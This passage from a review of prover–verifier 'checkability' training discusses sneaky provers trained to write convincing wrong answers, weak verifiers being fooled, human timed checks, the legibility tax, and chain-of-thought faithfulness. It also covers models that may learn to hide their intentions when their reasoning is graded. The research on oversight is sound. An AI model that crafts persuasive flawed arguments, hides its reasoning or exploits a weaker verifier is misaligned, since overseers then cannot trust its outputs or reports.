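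Kirchner and colleagues measured this risk by training a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, using a new model for every 400 steps of prover training. They report its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Under the main reward, the AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, it stayed high in every round, which may explain why that reward did not reliably produce tougher verifiers.

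The −1 in the main reward probably helps here. It applies to every solution that is less convincing than average, in both roles, so it pushes both toward whatever style the verifier already scores highly. The correctness-gated reward lets the sneaky prover settle on an easily recognized style, as long as its answers are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing only the −1, and they warn that they may have tuned the correctness-gated reward badly.

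### How large the verifier should be

Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but it broke down at a ten-thousandth. In one helpful solution from that run, the prover wrote many sentences saying it would define "useful concepts," then treated a question about a man's age as one about dollars.

Training also failed with a verifier as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking helps less as the solver's and verifier's solutions become more similar. This may be another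 cause, since it would weaken a same-sized verifier even if the prover did not try to exploit it.

Both failures may partly reflect tuning. Kirchner and colleagues mainly adjusted the share of training solutions taken from each earlier round. They tuned this share for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and reused the same value for the others.

### The need for known answers

The procedure uses known answers at every stage, to label the verifier's training data, balance the correct and incorrect solutions, and check whether a solution fits the prover's role. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on problems without them. They could not test this because they used only one dataset.

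That dataset is also easy. Its problems have fairly standard solutions, and the prover had seen some of them in its initial math training. A repeat with a prover that had no such training gave similar results, so that earlier exposure probably does not explain them. The procedure has not been tested on harder mathematics or computer code.

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels beat verifiers trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks, and they don't need Lean once trained. However, the incorrect steps are mistakes that the language model Claude happened to make, and these may cover only a narrow range of errors. A sneaky prover could supply a wider range, including errors designed to escape notice.

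### Verifiers with no special training

A developer could skip the training and ask an existing model to act as verifier. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tried this in *Trust but Verify*, without changing either model's weights. The prover states an answer and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier can accept, reject or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. They say that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to this protocol.

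Zhang and colleagues then tested the protocol with a dishonest prover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but defended a wrong one. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

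Haiku was no better at catching honest mistakes. In ordinary runs on the same questions, it accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong initial answers (15%) without revision, along with 101 of its 151 right ones (67%). The numbers are small, and honest mistakes probably cluster on the hardest questions, so this doesn't mean that deceptive answers are easier to catch than honest mistakes.

The low acceptance rates are also weak evidence of how a prover trained to deceive would perform. Sonnet followed a prompt and got no feedback from one question to the next, whereas a sneaky prover in checkability training learns over thousands of steps what its verifier accepts. Zhang and colleagues caution that two fixed strategies do not represent every adaptive prover.

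On harder questions, Haiku could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. On 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25% of its right ones. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the figures were 37% and 73%. The verifier evidently needs some knowledge of the subject, even when the prover has to explain its answer.

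### Training proof writers and proof checkers together

No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it trained a released model with helpful and sneaky provers, and OpenAI named none in its account of the 2024 work. The most similar model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe alternating between training a verifier of mathematical proofs and training a generator that writes them.

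Experts first scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to predict the scores. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the reported flaws were real, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

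The generator earns reward for proofs that the verifier scores highly and for assessing its own proofs honestly. As the generator improves, the verifier needs new training examples, and expert scoring becomes slow. In the last two iterations, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure. The verifier analyzes each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. In checks, these scores agreed well with expert judgment.

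With a large search at test time, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs.

The method differs from checkability training in two ways that matter for oversight. First, it has no sneaky role, so the verifier is under pressure only from a generator trained to score highly, much as when Kirchner and colleagues rewarded convincingness alone. Second, the verifier is no weaker than the generator, which starts each iteration from the verifier's weights. Reliability comes from checking repeatedly, with up to 64 analyses of a single proof. This can produce better proofs, but it does not show that a weaker, trusted model could check them.

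Joint training can also fail when the two sides have no reason to oppose each other. *V<sub>1</sub>* (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to judge them. Without a safeguard, the model learned to give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but was not useful. When its training included pairs of incorrect programs, it could also start writing empty programs, which are easy to judge. A sneaky prover has no incentive to do this, because an empty program would not convince the verifier.

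Later proof-writing models have built on DeepSeek's work. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs, then trained it further with rewards based on a grading rubric. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses DeepSeek's search procedure, writing 128 proofs of a hard problem, checking each 64 times and revising the best 32. It also found that an automatic grader overrated DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on a set of olympiad-level problems, giving them an average of 73.8, about 12 points more than human experts had. A different scoring rule lowered the average to 57.7, about 4 points below the experts' rating.

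## Whether people can check the answers, and what this costs in accuracy

In checkability training, the reward comes from a small model and no people take part, so the helpful prover's solutions may become easier for the model to check but not for people. Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to people by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution.

### A timed test with 75 people

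The solutions came from the starting model, from the helpful prover at the end of each round, and from a model trained only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. The contractors judged whether each solution was correct, without a calculator, scratch paper or outside help, and guessed if time ran out. About half the solutions from each source were correct, so guessing would be right about half the time. The contractors weren't told whether their judgments were right and worked for no more than four hours, which limited the effects of practice and tiredness. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person, and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

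People could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct. When they checked solutions from the model trained only for correctness, they made nearly twice as many errors and took longer. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where users most need to be able to check the answers.

People checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly with each round of training, and by the end they did as well as they had with the starting model's solutions. Checkability training therefore let the model solve many more problems while keeping its solutions as easy to check as they were at the start.

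One solution from the test is correct but poorly written. The problem asks for the total weight of five animals and their container, and the solution gives 260 pounds. But it also states that the pink frog "is a green toad," recopies most of the sum after each addition, and ends with "260 ill." Kirchner and colleagues do not say which model wrote it. A patient reader can still follow it, unlike the later solutions from the model trained only for correctness.

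The helpful prover explains its solutions in smaller steps than the starting model. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model solves this in two short lines. After five rounds of training, the helpful prover restates each fact before using it and does one multiplication at a time.

Two features of the test complicate the comparison with the correctness-only model. That model wrote long solutions, which are harder to judge in 45 seconds even when every sentence is clear. Kirchner and colleagues also left out problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions. A more accurate model gets every solution right on more of the easy problems, so the problems that remain may be harder for people too. Leaving out those problems could exaggerate the harm from training on correctness alone. It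 cannot explain why people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, because that prover also became more accurate over the rounds, which would tend to leave harder problems.

The problems were also easy enough that many contractors could have solved them and compared their own answers with the ones they were given. Readers who couldn't solve a problem themselves would have to rely on the written argument alone, and the test provides little evidence about how well they could judge it.

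### Whether the sneaky prover fools people

The incorrect solutions in the main test came from models trained to give correct ones, so the test measures how well people catch unintended mistakes. The evidence on deliberate flaws comes from an earlier pilot in which 10 contractors had at most one minute per solution. They judged most sneaky solutions correctly, but their accuracy on these fell in later rounds.

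The pilot's design makes this decline hard to trust. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so they had been doing the job longer by the time they saw solutions from later rounds. Tiredness alone could have caused the decline, or practice could have made a real decline look smaller. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason, but their abstract reports the result without the warning.

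The sneaky solutions make the result plausible. In OpenAI's example from round 1, the prover correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 36. Anyone who knows the multiplication table can spot this error. In round 3, the prover multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and the father 75. The arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the error.

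The only human data on provers rewarded for convincingness alone comes from the same pilot, in which people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of that training. If the result is sound, training a prover only to convince the verifier does not make its answers easier for people to check, which would be a good reason to have helpful and sneaky roles. But nobody has compared training with and without these roles in a properly controlled test with people.

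### The legibility tax

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax* and cite *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), an essay by their coauthor Jan Leike. The essay does not use that phrase but defines a broader *performance tax*, which is how much worse a model gets at a task because its developers made it safer or more helpful.

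Kim and Lee read the 2024 results as about 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. By that reading, the helpful prover is 20 percentage points less accurate and gives twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI says in its summary that the method achieved half of the improvement from training on correctness alone. The two accounts agree if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems, though neither states this figure.

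Leike also suggests measuring such a tax by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If a model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its less aligned counterpart, the tax is 100%. Kirchner and colleagues give no such figure, so it is unclear how much extra computation a developer would need to recover the lost accuracy by having the helpful prover try several times.

How large a performance tax is acceptable depends on the use. Leike argues even a 10% tax could be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold cost might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they don't have to compete for customers.

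Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their measurement is too pessimistic, because the prover in their 2024 work used the same text to solve the problem and to explain the solution to the reader. Language models solve problems more accurately when they write out intermediate steps, but the steps that help the model may include repeated attempts and shorthand that make the text harder to read. Making the text tidier may therefore have interfered with solving the problem. The researchers propose that one model should solve the problem in whatever way works best, and a second should turn the result into an argument that people can check.

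### One model to solve, another to explain

Kim and Lee built a version of this proposal, which they call a decoupled prover–verifier game. It works as follows:

1. A *solver* trains only to get correct answers. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. A *translator* receives a problem and one of the solver's solutions, and writes a new solution. In its faithful role, it earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier.
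3. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the correct answer, and earns reward for a convincing argument for a different one. Knowing the answer saves it from having to solve the problem just to avoid getting it right.
4. The *verifier* trains on solutions from both roles and learns to predict whether the final answer is correct.

The translator and verifier train in alternating rounds, as in the 2024 work. Kim and Lee prove that at a verifier-leading equilibrium, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts exactly the correct answers it sees from either role. This verifier would reject any incorrect solution.

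The difficult case is when the solver gets the answer wrong, for example by saying that Shawna's father is 36. The faithful translator must keep that answer, so its objective in the theorem is the same as the sneaky translator's, which is to convince the verifier of a wrong answer. This does no harm at equilibrium, because the verifier rejects every argument for 36. Before equilibrium, however, a skilled translator could make the solver's mistakes more persuasive.

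Kim and Lee try to prevent this in training by reversing part of the reward. The translator writes four solutions at a time, and the verifier's scores are rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows an example in the faithful role.

| What the translator does | Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, very convincing | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
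| Keeps the answer, fairly convincing | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Keeps the answer, unconvincing | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the most convincing defense of its answer earns less than a moderately convincing one, but an unconvincing defense earns even less. This holds for any set of four scores, because none of them can be more than 1.73 standard deviations above their average, so the reversed reward stays above −2. The translator also has no incentive to correct a wrong answer, since changing the answer always carries a penalty of 2, so the user depends on the verifier to reject it.

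On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right 57.0% of the time and the solver with the translator 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method reached 22.3%, and the untrained model 9.6%. Adding the translator barely changed accuracy because it kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. A translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have done just as well on this measure.

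The result therefore shows that the method removes the tax on accuracy, but not that it helps readers, because Kim and Lee did not test it with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and they include samples. The method also needs more computation, because a second model has to write a second solution. In Leike's terms, this extra computation is the tax, instead of lower accuracy.

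The 22.3% figure is a poor guide to the size of the tax in OpenAI's experiment, because Kim and Lee used a small model from 2023 and altered the 2024 method for their baseline. That baseline achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that training for correctness brought, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee suggest that it may have performed poorly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. If so, giving an ordinary prover private working space might remove much of the tax without a separate translator. They leave testing this to future work.

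### A clear proof may not show how the model reasoned

Kim and Lee call a translation *faithful* if it gives the same final answer as the solver. Researchers also use the word in a stronger sense, for an explanation that describes how a model actually reached its answer. A translation can be faithful in the first sense but not the second. Suppose the solver answers the problem about Shawna's father with 45 because it memorized that answer in training. The translator can still write that 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45. The proof is valid and a reader is right to accept it, but it misrepresents how the solver found the answer.

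Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets the reader judge whether the answer is correct, however the model found it. An explanation describes the model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct, and can be too complex for anyone to follow. They argue that correctness matters more when the stakes are high.

This is convincing for mathematics, where a valid proof settles the question regardless of who wrote it or why. It is less convincing when a reader can check only part of the case. An AI system that recommends a supplier might give accurate prices and delivery times but leave out the reason it preferred that supplier. Checking each stated fact would not reveal the omission, but reading the system's reasoning might.

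Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. A developer may therefore want to leave the working alone even if making it legible did not reduce accuracy. Using a separate translator avoids this particular pressure, because the solver is never rewarded for being convincing. Overseers could then check the translated argument for errors and read the original working for signs of bad intent.

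Keeping a model's working out of the grading is harder than it sounds. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, the models that assigned rewards could see the working of the model being trained, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic has also accidentally let reward models see this working.

### Whether newer models show the same tension

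Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a *trace*, before they answer. Their developers train them largely on whether the final answer is correct, much like the 2024 model whose solutions became unintelligible. If accuracy also trades off against intelligibility across models, the most accurate ones should write traces that are less useful to weaker models.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this on 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models. The questions came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission tests. To keep the comparison fair, they used only questions that all 12 models had answered correctly. They cut each trace off at many points and gave the opening part to a much smaller model, which had to finish the problem. A trace's usefulness score is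 the small model's average accuracy over all the cuts. If the small model fails until it has seen 40% of the trace and succeeds from then on, the trace scores about 0.6.

More accurate models tended to produce less useful traces. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, or −0.37 after allowing for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th on usefulness. A trace could score well just by stating the answer early, but the order of the models stayed much the same when openings that contained the answer were excluded.

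Kimi-K2-Thinking is a clear exception, since it ranked first on usefulness and third on accuracy, at 70%. DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy also rounds to 70%, ranked third on usefulness. A highly accurate model can evidently still produce useful traces.

The overall pattern is also weaker than the headline correlation. The published overall rankings of the 12 models give a rank correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Roytburg and colleagues plot each model separately on each set of questions, which may explain the difference. Comparing models that differ in size, design and training data cannot show that training for accuracy made any of them less legible. Showing this would require following one model through its training, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

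Traces that are useful to a small model may also not be easy for a person to read. Roytburg and colleagues found that this usefulness helps predict whether weak models can verify traces in mathematics and logic, but less so on factual questions. They did not test people. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked next to last for repetition, and its traces, like those of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, ran to roughly 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 words, which is too long for anyone to read in 45 seconds. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked first for brevity, but it was the least accurate of the 12 models and ranked seventh for usefulness.

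Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning traces. Users of those models already read a rewritten version of the reasoning, and they cannot tell what it omits without the original.
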